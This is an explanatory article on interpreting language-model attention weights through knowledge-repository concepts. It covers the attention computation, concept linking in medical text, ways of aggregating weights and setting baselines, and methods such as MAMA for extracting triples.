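# Explaining a language model's attention patterns with concepts from knowledge repositories

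## Attention weights, knowledge repositories and post-hoc explanation

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, usually one small piece at a time. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design built around attention. At each position in a text, the network takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights are numbers between 0 and 1, and anyone who can run the model on their own machine can read them, so it is tempting to use them to explain what the model does.

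The simplest attention display shades the words that received the most weight. More ambitious methods look those words up in a knowledge repository, a curated store of concepts and their relations, and describe the attention using the repository's concepts. For example, instead of just seeing "aspirin" and "headache" shaded, a reader learns that the model connected a painkiller with a symptom. These methods do not require changes to the model. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting descriptions accurately explain why the model produced its output.

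### How a head computes its weights

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or punctuation marks. The cuts can look arbitrary. For example, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), "Ralph" is a single token when a space comes before it but splits into "R" and "alph" when none does. A name such as "acetylsalicylic acid" usually becomes several tokens, although a repository stores it as one name.

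The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and each compute their own attention pattern. It also contains a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. The original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had six layers for reading the input and six for producing the output, with eight heads per attention layer. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers of 96 heads, so it produces 9,216 attention patterns for a single input.

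Within a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value vector. Stacking these for all tokens gives the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the head computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The product $QK^{T}$ holds a score for every pair of tokens: the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so that every row becomes a set of positive shares adding up to 1. These shares are the attention weights, and the full table of them is the head's attention pattern.

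Suppose each word in the sentence "Aspirin treats headache" is one token. To compute its output for "headache", the head compares the query of "headache" with the keys of all three words. Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0 after division by $\sqrt{d}$.

| Token attended to | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| treats | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
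| headache | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, so the weight on "Aspirin" is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or 0.67. The head then multiplies the value vectors of "Aspirin", "treats" and "headache" by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively, and adds the results. These weights form one row of the pattern, and the other two words have their own rows.

The division by $\sqrt{d}$ affects how the weights should be read. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so vectors with more entries produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues used $d = 64$, for which scores of 2, 1 and 0 correspond to raw dot products of 16, 8 and 0. With the division, softmax gives the top word a weight of about 0.67. Without it, the three weights would be about 0.9997, 0.0003 and almost exactly zero, although the ranking of the words would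 be the same. A weight of 0.67 therefore does not measure importance on a fixed scale, since it depends on how sharply a particular head separates high scores from low ones.

Some models also restrict the direction of attention. In models that generate text, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. "Headache" can therefore attend to the earlier token "Aspirin", but not the reverse. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which much of the research on attention uses, has no such mask, so its tokens can attend in both directions.

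Elhage and colleagues rewrote the computation in a form that shows what the weights do and do not cover. Write $x_j$ for the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer, and $A_{ij}$ for the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The head's output at token $i$ is

$$h_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

Here $W_V$ makes the value vectors, and $W_O$ converts their weighted sum into a vector that the head adds to the model's running representation of token $i$. The query and key matrices appear only inside $A_{ij}$, while $W_O$ and $W_V$ appear only outside it. A head therefore has a query-key part, which determines where it attends, and an output-value part, which determines what an attended token contributes.

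Their thought experiment separates the two by running the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second holds those patterns fixed. In the small attention-only models they studied, the logits (the raw scores for possible next tokens) then become a linear function of the input tokens, because all the non-linearity was in the choice of where to attend. For "Aspirin treats headache", the attention weight of 0.67 comes entirely from the query-key part. The output-value part might use the vector of "Aspirin" to raise the logit of "pain", lower it, or barely change it, and the attention weight would be 0.67 in each case.

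Even so, researchers had an early reason to look for meaning in attention patterns. Vaswani and colleagues inspected some from their own translation models and remarked that individual heads clearly performed different tasks, and that many seemed to follow the syntactic and semantic structure of sentences. They presented this as a side benefit of the design and supported it with a few examples. Checking whether a head follows semantic structure requires an independent record of that structure.

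### What the repositories hold

Knowledge repositories supply such a record. Most of what they hold can be written as triples, which are facts of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (aspirin, treats, headache). The "head" of a triple is its first member and is unrelated to attention heads. A knowledge graph is a repository that arranges its triples as a network, with concepts as points and relations as labelled links.

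WordNet, a dictionary begun at Princeton University in the 1980s, groups words that share a sense into sets and links the sets to each other. Open English Wordnet, a continuation of the project, lists five names for one sense: aspirin, acetylsalicylic acid, Bayer, Empirin and St. Joseph. It defines them as a drug against pain, inflammation and fever. HyperDic's *acetylsalicylic acid* shows the same entry with its links, which place aspirin under the broader term "analgesic, painkiller" and so give the triple (aspirin, is a, analgesic). The name "Bayer" presents a difficulty because it is also the name of a company.

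*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a looser kind of graph, which connects words and phrases by labelled links and draws on many sources. Much of it is everyday knowledge. It includes two triples that no medical database would contain: (aspirin, AtLocation, a medicine cabinet), with a weight of 2.83, and (a delicatessen, UsedFor, meeting a friend for lunch), with a weight of 1.0. Volunteers contributed both through a project called Open Mind Common Sense. The weights belong to the links in the graph and are unrelated to attention weights.

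Wikidata is a collaboratively edited database hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, which also hosts Wikipedia. Each item has an identifier starting with Q, and each property has one starting with P. Aspirin is Q18216, headache is Q86, and the property "medical condition treated" is P2175, so the fact that aspirin treats headache is written (Q18216, P2175, Q86). The identifiers stay the same whatever language or name a text uses.

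The Unified Medical Language System, or UMLS, does something similar for medicine by merging many existing vocabularies. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Unique Identifiers in the Metathesaurus*, the aim is to work out what each name means in its source vocabulary and link names that have the same meaning. In the library's example, the concept Headache (C0018681) groups five entries from five vocabularies. These entries have four distinct spellings, which reduce to three terms when trivial variation is ignored. The library also assigns every concept at least one semantic type, a broad category such as drugs or symptoms, which lets researchers study attention to a whole class of concepts.

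The description of an attention weight from "headache" to "Aspirin" depends on the repository. With WordNet it is attention to an analgesic, and with Wikidata it can be an instance of treatment. WordNet has no relation for treatment and mentions aspirin's uses only in the text of its definition. If an attention head tracked which drugs treat which conditions, a comparison with WordNet's links would miss it. A failure to find a match may therefore be due to a gap in the repository as easily as to an absence in the model.

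### Explaining a model after training

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's behavior without changing the model's training or design. Researchers usually contrast such explanations with models designed to be interpretable from the start. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that highlight explanations, which mark the parts of an input that mattered for a prediction, are typically post-hoc and therefore widely applicable.

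Attention weights are only one source of such highlights. Sun lists several others: deleting or masking a token and measuring how the output changes, following gradients from the output back to the input, fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single input, and estimating each token's average contribution across many combinations of tokens. All of these use the model's output, whereas the head computes an attention weight before the model has produced any. The weight therefore takes no extra computation, but it also has no built-in link to the answer.

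Attention weights suit work with knowledge repositories in one respect, because each weight belongs to a pair of tokens and a triple also joins a pair. Sun points out that scoring each token separately misses interactions. In a fact-checking task, for instance, the correspondence between a name in the claim and the same name in the evidence may support the verdict. The shared pairwise form makes it seem natural to match weights to triples, but it is not by itself evidence that the weight and the relation are connected.

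In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards for judging explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. An explanation can have either without the other, and they consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

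An explanation can help people without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking displays and make better decisions, yet every display would be false about what drove the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. This matters for concept-linked attention because a sentence like "the model connected a painkiller with a symptom" can sound right even when it is false.

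Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires experiments on the model. In an ablation, researchers switch off a part of the model, such as one attention head, and observe what changes in the output. In erasure, a similar method, they remove words from the input. Jacovi and Goldberg treat any map of important words as a claim that erasure can test. If the explanation is right, removing the words it ranks highest should change the model's decision, and removing those it ranks lowest should not. They also point out that all such maps assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse. A method that adds up attention weights over all the words for one concept makes the same assumption.

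They do not expect any method to pass every test. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from what the model did on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find them. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. On that view, asking whether concepts explain attention is too coarse, since a method might be faithful enough for one head on medical questions and useless for another head in the same layer.

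### Why researchers wanted concepts

The push for explanations in terms of concepts came largely from people who wanted to use language models in medicine and education. *Semantics of the Black-Box* (Gaur, Faldu and Sheth, 2020) observes that clinicians routinely prefer a method whose results they can follow to a better one that nobody can explain. In one of its examples, a pretrained model read a post by someone whom others had insisted was depressed, despite manic episodes that do not fit that diagnosis. The model wrongly answered yes when asked whether this person suffers from depression. An attention display might shade "depression" and "manic episodes", but it could not show a clinician whether the model had related the two as a diagnostic manual would.

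Gaur and colleagues give a similar example from education. A student gets a question on projectile motion wrong. Using a graph of which school topics depend on which others, a system can trace the error to quadratic equations, a topic from the year before, which a teacher can then review with the student. A predicted score with a few highlighted test items would help the teacher much less. Gaur and colleagues also catalogue existing techniques, including ways of transforming attention weights to make them easier to interpret, and judge them all insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

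Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2021) make the complaint more bluntly in *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI*. They write that features at the level of words and tokens are "of little to no use to a domain expert" who has to evaluate a model. A doctor needs to see the output set against the concepts in clinical guidelines. In their account, the missing step is abstraction, which turns low-level features into the concepts that people reason with. In their example, a patient's records and questionnaire answers together indicate insomnia, a concept to which a doctor can apply a guideline.

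It is hard to dispute this as an account of how experts talk to each other, but there is little evidence for it as a finding about explanations. Both articles argue from illustrations, and neither reports an experiment in which clinicians or teachers used both token highlights and concept-level explanations of the same model. For the remark about domain experts, Sheth and colleagues cite a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (a technique that lets a model look up documents), which did not study experts reading highlights. Their argument also concerns what users can understand, and it does not imply that a translation into concepts is faithful to the model.

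These authors mainly proposed putting the knowledge into the model, which they call knowledge infusion, rather than relabelling an unchanged model's attention. Shallow infusion adds domain knowledge at the start, for instance through word vectors rebuilt with domain terms, while deep infusion couples a knowledge graph to the network's inner layers. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, say that post-hoc techniques serve developers who are troubleshooting a system and have limited value for its end users. They cite a mental-health assistant trained to map text onto the concepts of a diagnostic model. Expert satisfaction with it reached 70%, against 47% for a pipeline around an older OpenAI language model. These figures measure satisfaction with the systems' responses, not the faithfulness of their explanations. Sheth, Roy and Gaur also concede that infusion can fail to deliver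 explanations when a network absorbs a knowledge graph in compressed form, because the graph's explicit meaning is lost and users must return to post-hoc techniques.

Three systems build knowledge from a repository into the model. K-BERT inserts triples into the input sentence and restricts which tokens may attend to them. KnowBERT adds components to BERT that link words to entities and mix the entities' vectors into the text's representation. KW-ATTN trains a text classifier with attention over both concepts and words, and crowdworkers judged that the concepts made it easier to interpret. All three use concepts to compute their output, whereas in post-hoc matching an analyst adds the concepts afterwards as labels, which do not affect the model's output.

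That does not settle which approach explains more. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing, and a model may receive a concept without using it. The post-hoc approach also has the practical advantage of applying to the model people actually use, even if only its developer could afford to retrain it. But it needs evidence that the concept is present in the computation at all, which infusion at least partly ensures by design.

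### What the explanation has to establish

In the running example, a model has read "Aspirin treats headache" and answers "aspirin" when asked what to take for a headache. Suppose a post-hoc method reports that the model gave this answer because a head attended from the symptom headache to the drug aspirin. An explanation of this form contains four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The method named the right concepts. Somebody, or some program, decided that these tokens mean the drug and the symptom. The decision is easy for "aspirin" and harder for "Bayer", and the repository may offer several correct names at different levels, such as aspirin, analgesic and drug.

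2. The match is better than chance. A weight of 0.67 is twice the third that an even split over three tokens would give. But Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly by position, for example to the previous token. If this head gives 0.67 to whatever word comes two places earlier, the drug has received nothing special. With thousands of heads to search, some will line up with almost any relation by accident.

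3. The attended tokens affected the output. The weight shows where the head attended, and the answer also depends on the output-value part and on everything else in the model. If the answer stays the same when researchers ablate the head or block its attention to "Aspirin", the word "because" is unwarranted.

4. The concept itself made the difference, and not the position or wording of the tokens that express it. A head that merely copies an earlier word could pass the test of affecting the output, since "aspirin" is both the attended word and the answer. If the concept matters, the effect should survive when "acetylsalicylic acid" replaces "aspirin" in the text, and it should disappear when a word with a different meaning takes the same place.

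## How attention weights are assigned to concepts

To assign the token weights in an attention pattern to concepts in a repository, an analyst has to decide which stretches of text count as mentions, which repository entry each mention refers to, which tokens belong to the mention, how to combine the weights on those tokens, and which heads to include. Each of these decisions can change the reported result, even though the model stays the same.

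For example, a clinical note of 20 tokens might contain the phrase "acute heart failure" and end with "furosemide", a drug that removes excess fluid from the body. The analyst wants to know how much attention one head gives to the disease when it computes its output for the drug.

### Finding the mentions

A mention is a stretch of text that names a concept. Programs find mentions by looking phrases up in a dictionary or by using a model trained on annotated text, and they differ greatly in how many they find. In *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) ran two common medical tools, MetaMap and scispaCy, on exam questions from the MedQA benchmark. MetaMap found an average of 116.5 UMLS concepts per question, nearly one for every word and about twice as many as scispaCy found. When a tool marks this many concepts, almost any attention weight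 falls on one, so saying that a head "attends to medical concepts" means little.

Stricter tools miss some mentions. Zeng and colleagues also inspected the released data of QA-GNN, a question-answering system that used scispaCy with a reduced version of UMLS, and found no linked concept in 58.8% of the answer options. General-purpose language models miss many mentions too. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on finding and coding the concepts in hospital discharge summaries, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found about 55% of the concepts. If the program misses "acute heart failure", the analyst will count the attention weight on those words as belonging to no concept.

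### Linking mentions to entries

Concept linking matches each mention of a concept in a text to an entry in a knowledge repository. The 2025AB release of UMLS holds 3.49 million concepts under 17.39 million names, so a linker usually has several candidates and needs context to select one. *LongBEL* (Remaki, Tannier and Gérardin, 2026) gives the example of the abbreviation "PET" in a note about a pregnant woman. A linker that uses only the nearby text links it to petechial haemorrhage, a kind of bleeding under the skin. The paper's system, also called LongBEL, uses the whole note, including the high blood pressure and the protein in the urine, and correctly links it to pre-eclamptic toxemia.

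Recent accuracy figures for medical text vary widely.

| Linker | Text | Correct links | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBEL, best version | English research abstracts | 80.6% | Remaki and colleagues |
| LongBEL, best version | Spanish clinical reports | 63.6% to 71.0% | Remaki and colleagues |
| scispaCy | English research abstracts | 53.8% | Remaki and colleagues |
| scispaCy | English exam answer options | 46.7% | Zeng and colleagues |
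| Claude Opus 4.6 | English discharge summaries | 45.3% | Born and colleagues |
| MetaMap | English exam answer options | 35.6% | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | English discharge summaries | 29.8% | Born and colleagues |

The rows are not directly comparable. Remaki and colleagues and Born and colleagues gave the linkers the correct mentions in advance, which makes the task easier. Zeng and colleagues checked by hand every link that the two tools returned, but for only 40 answer options, and they counted a link as incorrect if it was true but clinically uninformative. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing linker, which produced many of the reference labels, so their accuracy figures partly measure agreement with that linker. This objection applies less to their finding that between 14% and 19% of the codes the models produced for the given mentions did not exist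 in the edition of the vocabulary they were told to use. Short abbreviations for blood tests caused the most trouble. Newer models have since replaced the ones Born and colleagues tested.

The linker is also more accurate on text similar to its training data. When Remaki and colleagues tested LongBEL on the Spanish reports, it got 25.6% right after training on the English abstracts and 65.3% right after training on the Spanish reports.

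Even the same linker links text to different concepts when the edition of the repository changes. Zeng and colleagues changed only the UMLS release and kept scispaCy's mention finder the same. Each later release changed the set of linked concepts for at least 99.4% of the MedQA questions. Limiting UMLS to two of its source vocabularies, as three published systems did, reduced the average number of concepts per question from 67.5 to about one. Yet 84% of the publications that Zeng and colleagues reviewed did not specify the UMLS release.

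These errors matter more for pairs of concepts, because both links have to be right. If errors were independent, a linker with 80% accuracy would get both right 64% of the time, and one with 45% accuracy only 20% of the time. But errors are not always independent. LongBEL keeps a record of its earlier links to make later ones consistent, and Remaki and colleagues show a case in which it repeated a wrong link for later mentions in the same document.

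Random errors tend to weaken a real match between attention and concepts, but systematic errors can create a false one. Suppose a linker assigns every occurrence of the word "cold" to the illness, and a head attends to that word whatever it means. The head's attention will match the illness concept perfectly, even though both the linker and the head respond to the word regardless of its meaning.

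### Combining weights over tokens

The linker outputs the start and end positions of each mention in the text, and the tokenizer does the same for each token, so the analyst can match mentions to tokens by position. Names often cover several tokens, so the analyst needs a rule for combining the tokens' attention weights.

The usual rule for converting attention between tokens into attention between whole words comes from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). BERT's tokenizer had split about 8% of the words in their data into pieces. They summed the weights over the pieces of the word receiving attention and averaged them over the pieces of the word giving it. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so averaging keeps the attending word's total at 1, whereas summing over two attending pieces would make it 2.

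The same rule applies to names with several words. In the example, suppose "furosemide" gives 0.12 to "acute", 0.08 to "heart" and 0.10 to "failure". The disease then receives the sum, 0.30. If the tokenizer had split "furosemide" into two pieces that gave the disease 0.40 and 0.20, the average would also be 0.30.

Averaging over the attended tokens instead gives 0.10, which treats the disease as no more important than a single word of its name. Using only the first token's weight gives 0.12. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses a first-piece rule for split words, but to choose a vector for the word, a task in which no weights have to add up to 1. The drawback of summing is that it favours long names. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a four-token name gets four times as much as a one-token name, so any comparison has to allow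 for the number of tokens.

### Choosing heads and layers

Even the small version of BERT has 144 attention heads, and the simplest way to get a single weight for a concept is to average across them. Averaging can hide a head that gives the concept a high weight. Suppose the input has 20 tokens, three of which name a disease. If one head in a layer of 12 gives the disease a weight of 0.60 and each of the other 11 gives it 0.12, the average is 0.16. That is close to the 0.15 the disease would receive if attention were spread evenly over all the tokens.

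The average over all heads also describes the text more than the model. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared 67 models by how much attention each token received over all heads and attending positions. They weighted the attention by the size of what each head passes on, but the results changed little without this weighting. After they removed the effect of position, a model's ranking of the tokens in a document correlated at 0.87 on average with the consensus of the other models. The way a model divided its total attention among its heads was much more specific to that model, with a correlation of 0.99 between two halves of the documents for the same model but 0.37 between models of different architectures. An explanation based on the all-head average would therefore look much the same for many models, including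 ones that gave different answers.

Researchers often select particular heads instead of averaging over all of them. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models combine evidence, does this because averaging would mix attention to the relevant letters with attention that serves other purposes. It keeps 15 heads in each Qwen model and 17 in each Gemma model. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark on matching idioms across languages, sums each head's attention over a phrase such as the idiom, keeps the ten heads with the highest totals for each example, and selects the 50 heads that appear most often across examples.

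The scoring rule affects which heads are kept. *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often a head's largest weight falls on a token that annotators marked as part of a disease's cause. In the furosemide example, a comma with a weight of 0.15 would outweigh each word of "acute heart failure", so the head would get no credit for the total of 0.30 it gives to the phrase.

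Selection also makes chance matches more likely. If an analyst tests 144 heads and accepts results that would occur by chance 5% of the time, about seven heads will pass even if none is related to the concept. The analyst can use a stricter threshold to account for the number of heads, or choose the heads on one set of texts and report their scores on another.

### Attention share and the enrichment ratio

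These choices lead to a measurement. Let $T_c$ be the set of tokens that mention concept $c$, and $Q$ the set of attending tokens under study, which may be a single word or the whole text. As before, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The attention share of the concept is

$$S(c)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in T_c}A_{ij}$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of attending tokens. For a pair of concepts, the attending tokens are those that mention the first concept, $a$, and the attended tokens are those that mention the second, $b$:

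$$S(a\to b)=\frac{1}{|T_a|}\sum_{i\in T_a}\sum_{j\in T_b}A_{ij}$$

The attention share between two concepts depends on direction. Models that generate text mask later tokens, so if "furosemide" comes after "acute heart failure" in the text, the share from "furosemide" to "acute heart failure" may be 0.30 while the share in the other direction is zero.

A share means little without a baseline. The enrichment ratio is

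$$E=\frac{S}{B}$$

where $B$ is the share the concept would receive under a stated baseline. The simplest baseline spreads attention evenly over all the tokens available. The disease covers 3 of 20 tokens, so $B$ is 0.15, and its share of 0.30 gives a ratio of 2.0. The head gives the disease twice as much attention as an even spread would.

Now suppose that the disease lies just before the drug, and that this head gives more weight to nearby words in general. The six tokens closest to "furosemide" receive 0.60 between them, and three of these are the words of "acute heart failure". Spread evenly over the six tokens, that 0.60 would give the disease 0.30, which is what it receives, so the ratio against this baseline falls to 1.0. The attention weights are the same in both calculations, but the extra weight on the disease is now explained by its closeness to the drug.

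Attention that seems to follow a concept can instead reflect word position. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next one. They also looked for heads that link a noun to another noun it modifies, as "heart" modifies "failure". The best head picked the right word 70.4% of the time, but always picking the next word was right 70.2% of the time. Experiments that compare concepts with other words at the same distance test further for this effect of position.

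The baseline also depends on how many tokens the model can attend to and whether the analyst counts separator tokens. In a model that generates text, the tenth token can attend only to itself and the nine before it, so an even spread would give a three-token concept 0.30 of the attention. BERT adds separator tokens to mark where each text ends, and Clark and colleagues found that these receive over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. Suppose the note has one separator, which receives 0.50 of the attention, and the disease receives 0.15. With the separator included, the baseline is 3 out of 21 and the ratio is 1.05. If the analyst removes the separator and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, the share becomes 0.30, the baseline 3 out of 20, and the ratio 2.0. Both ratios are correct, so a report has to state which one it gives.

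*BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of measurement to models trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Each amino acid is one token with known properties, so there was little room for linking errors. In the most closely matched head, 63.2% of the strong attention weights joined amino acids that touch when the protein folds, about 49 times the 1.3% rate among all pairs. Vig and colleagues counted only contacts at least six positions apart in the chain, so a head that simply gave more weight to neighbouring amino acids could not have produced this result.

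The paper counts a weight as strong only if it exceeds 0.3. This threshold would discard all the attention to "acute heart failure" in the example, because no single word receives more than 0.12. The paper also gives a version without a threshold, which adds up the weights themselves and suits long names better.

To check whether their results could be due to chance, Vig and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of heads, and compared each model with a version in which they had randomly shuffled the attention weights from each token. Shuffling is a useful test of whether a head attends to some tokens more than others, but it is not enough for text because it also removes any tendency to attend to nearby words. A head that always attends to the previous word could score higher than the shuffled version without responding to concepts.

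### Where the notion of a concept breaks down

The arithmetic assumes that each mention has one concept with clear boundaries. The word "cold" may refer to an illness or a low temperature, and in medical notes it can also abbreviate chronic obstructive lung disease. Linking the word to a different concept changes the label on an attention weight but not the weight itself. Even a correct link describes what the writer meant, which may differ from what the model represents at that point. In the first layer, no information has yet moved between tokens, so the key of "cold" is the same in "caught a cold" and "cold water", apart from any effect of position. A first-layer head therefore cannot use that key to favour one sense over the other.

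Nested concepts can lead to double counting. "Acute heart failure" contains "heart failure", which contains "heart". *Overview of BioASQ 2024* (2025), a report on a medical text processing competition, gives a similar example, "eye movement disorders", which contains "eye movement" and "eye", and notes that most medical datasets mark only mentions without nesting. With the weights above, "acute heart failure" has a share of 0.30 and a ratio of 2.0, while "heart failure" has a share of 0.18 and a ratio of 1.8. Each share is valid on its own, but adding them gives 0.48, more than the three words received. Keeping only the longest mention avoids this but misses a head that responds to heart failure of any kind.

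A text may also imply a concept without mentioning it. A note that lists insulin and a blood sugar reading suggests diabetes, but if no token refers to diabetes, the attention pattern has no column for it, so no attention can be assigned to it. An analyst could follow the repository's links from insulin to diabetes, but the number of linked concepts grows quickly. Starting from the concepts in a set of medical research questions, Zeng and colleagues reached thousands of UMLS concepts within two steps and more than a million within five.

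*LMExplainer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes concepts that the text doesn't mention. It retrieves related concepts from ConceptNet and trains a separate network with its own attention over them. The weights in its explanations come from that network, not from the language model's attention heads. The added network also helps choose the answer, so the explanations describe the combined system rather than the original model. On a test of everyday knowledge, Llama-2-7B scored 78.24% without the knowledge graph and 77.36% as part of LMExplainer.

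It can be hard to choose between a specific entry and its parent. If a text mentions aspirin and no other drug, the same token counts as aspirin, as an analgesic and as a drug. All three concepts have the same share and the same ratio, so the measurement cannot show which label fits the head. Suppose instead that a 20-token text has one token for aspirin, which receives 0.20 of the attention, and one for ibuprofen, which receives 0.02. Aspirin has a ratio of 4.0, but analgesics as a group have a ratio of only 2.2. This suggests that the head was not responding to painkillers in general, although position or wording could still explain the difference.

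Choosing between broader and narrower concepts is also difficult for linkers. Born and colleagues found that Amazon's medical linker would often return "adverse reaction" where the reference label was "adverse reaction to drug". Its score on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage was 0.25% when only its first suggestion counted, and 22.37% when any of its top five did. *UMCR* (2026) describes a newer linker that can look up a candidate's parents, children and siblings before selecting an entry. It may find the entry that best fits the text, but that entry may not be at the level that best describes the attention head.

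### Ranking keywords over a corpus

A single text offers few ways to tell these labels apart, and its attention pattern may be unusual. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, instead combine attention over a whole training corpus to find the words that go with each label a classifier predicts. For a word $w$ and a label $l$, their score is

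$$\text{score}(w,l)=\frac{\text{total attention to } w \text{ in documents the model labels } l}{\text{number of times } w \text{ occurs in the corpus}+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that keeps very rare words from getting high scores. Suppose "retailer" receives a total of 40 in articles that the model labels as business news and occurs 1,000 times in the corpus. With $\gamma$ set to 1,000, its score is 0.02. If "the" receives 200 but occurs two million times, its score is about 0.0001.

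In the version published in 2021, Shi and colleagues used the rankings to find quirks in their data. "Boston" and "Massachusetts" ranked high for business news because many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. The numbers 7, 8 and 9 ranked high for positive film reviews because reviewers often state their rating out of ten. A repository would correctly identify Boston as a city, but the explanation "the model attends to locations" would be misleading because the model learned this pattern from one newspaper's articles.

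Shi and colleagues describe the rankings as causal relationships between words and predictions, which goes further than their evidence. They used the scores to build a simple classifier that used only the five most attended words in each document, and its labels matched the original model's on about 85% of test documents. This shows that the highly attended words are good predictors of the model's label, but not that the model relied on them, since Shi and colleagues did not remove those words and rerun the model.

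The ranking step uses attention from a layer on top of the language model, which combines all the words into one summary of the document and learns its weights along with the classification task. If the classifier already has such a layer, the ranking step needs no extra training. A language model without one would need a substitute, such as the average over selected heads, which would bring back the problems of choosing heads.

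Shi and colleagues' concept-based explanations need extra training. They replace the summary layer with an Abstraction-Aggregation Network, which learns to sort the important words into a set number of clusters while it learns to classify. When they used ten clusters, some were easy to interpret, such as occupations or sports terms, but they describe three as meaningless. The clusters are not entries in a knowledge repository, and a person has to name them.

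An analyst can assign attention to repository concepts without this training by adding up the attention for all words linked to the same entry, so that "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" count together. A larger corpus will reduce the effect of unusual texts but not of systematic linking errors. If the linker always links "cold" to the illness, more documents will make the mistaken result look more certain.

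## Extracting knowledge-graph facts from attention weights

The methods described so far start from a concept and measure how much attention it receives. MAMA ("Match and Map"), presented in *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Liu and Song, 2020), works in the opposite direction. It uses attention weights to assemble triples such as (Dylan, is, songwriter), then looks for matching entries in a repository. The paper's results support the claim that attention weights can help find the words that express a relation in a sentence that already states it. They do not establish the paper's broader claim that MAMA recovers facts the model stored during training.

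### How the search works

MAMA runs an unmodified BERT or GPT-2 once over each sentence. A separate program, spaCy, marks the noun phrases, and MAMA treats each pair of them as a possible pair of entities. It averages the attention weights over all the heads in the last layer to get one weight for each pair of words, and uses these weights to search for the words that best connect the two entities.

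Wang and colleagues illustrate the search with the sentence "Dylan is a songwriter" and these weights:

| Attended word | Weight from "Dylan" | Weight from "is" | Weight from "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.3 | – | – |
| a | 0.1 | 0.2 | – |
| songwriter | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The search starts at "Dylan" with a score of 0 and only moves forward. The largest attention weight from "Dylan" is to "is", so the search adds "is" and the score rises to 0.3. The largest weight from "is" is to "songwriter", which adds 0.4. "Songwriter" is the second entity, so the search stops with a total score of 0.7. The word between the two entities becomes the relation, and the result is (Dylan, is, songwriter).

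Always taking the top word can miss a better route. MAMA therefore uses beam search, which keeps the six best partial triples at each step. A wider beam would also find the route through "is" and "a", which also scores 0.7 (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2). Longer routes add up more weights, so Wang and colleagues divide the score by the length of the triple. If length means the number of words, the shorter triple scores 0.23 and the longer one 0.175.

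MAMA also runs the search from right to left, because a sentence can mention the entities in the reverse order. With GPT-2, the search can use only the weights that later words give to earlier ones, because a mask hides later words. For example, "Dylan" gives "is" a weight of zero.

### Filters and Wikidata identifiers

Three filters remove poor candidates. The first drops triples with a score below 0.005, such as (Rolling Stone, wrote, pop song), which the search took from a sentence quoting the magazine's opinion of a song. The second drops relation phrases that join fewer than ten different pairs of entities in the corpus, which excludes overly specific phrases such as "signed to Sam Peckinpah's film". The third requires the relation to be an unbroken run of words, which rules out (Rolling Stone, wrote challenged, conventions).

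Wang and colleagues give the language model no extra training and call the method unsupervised, but they chose the thresholds, beam size and layer that worked best on a set of human-labelled facts.

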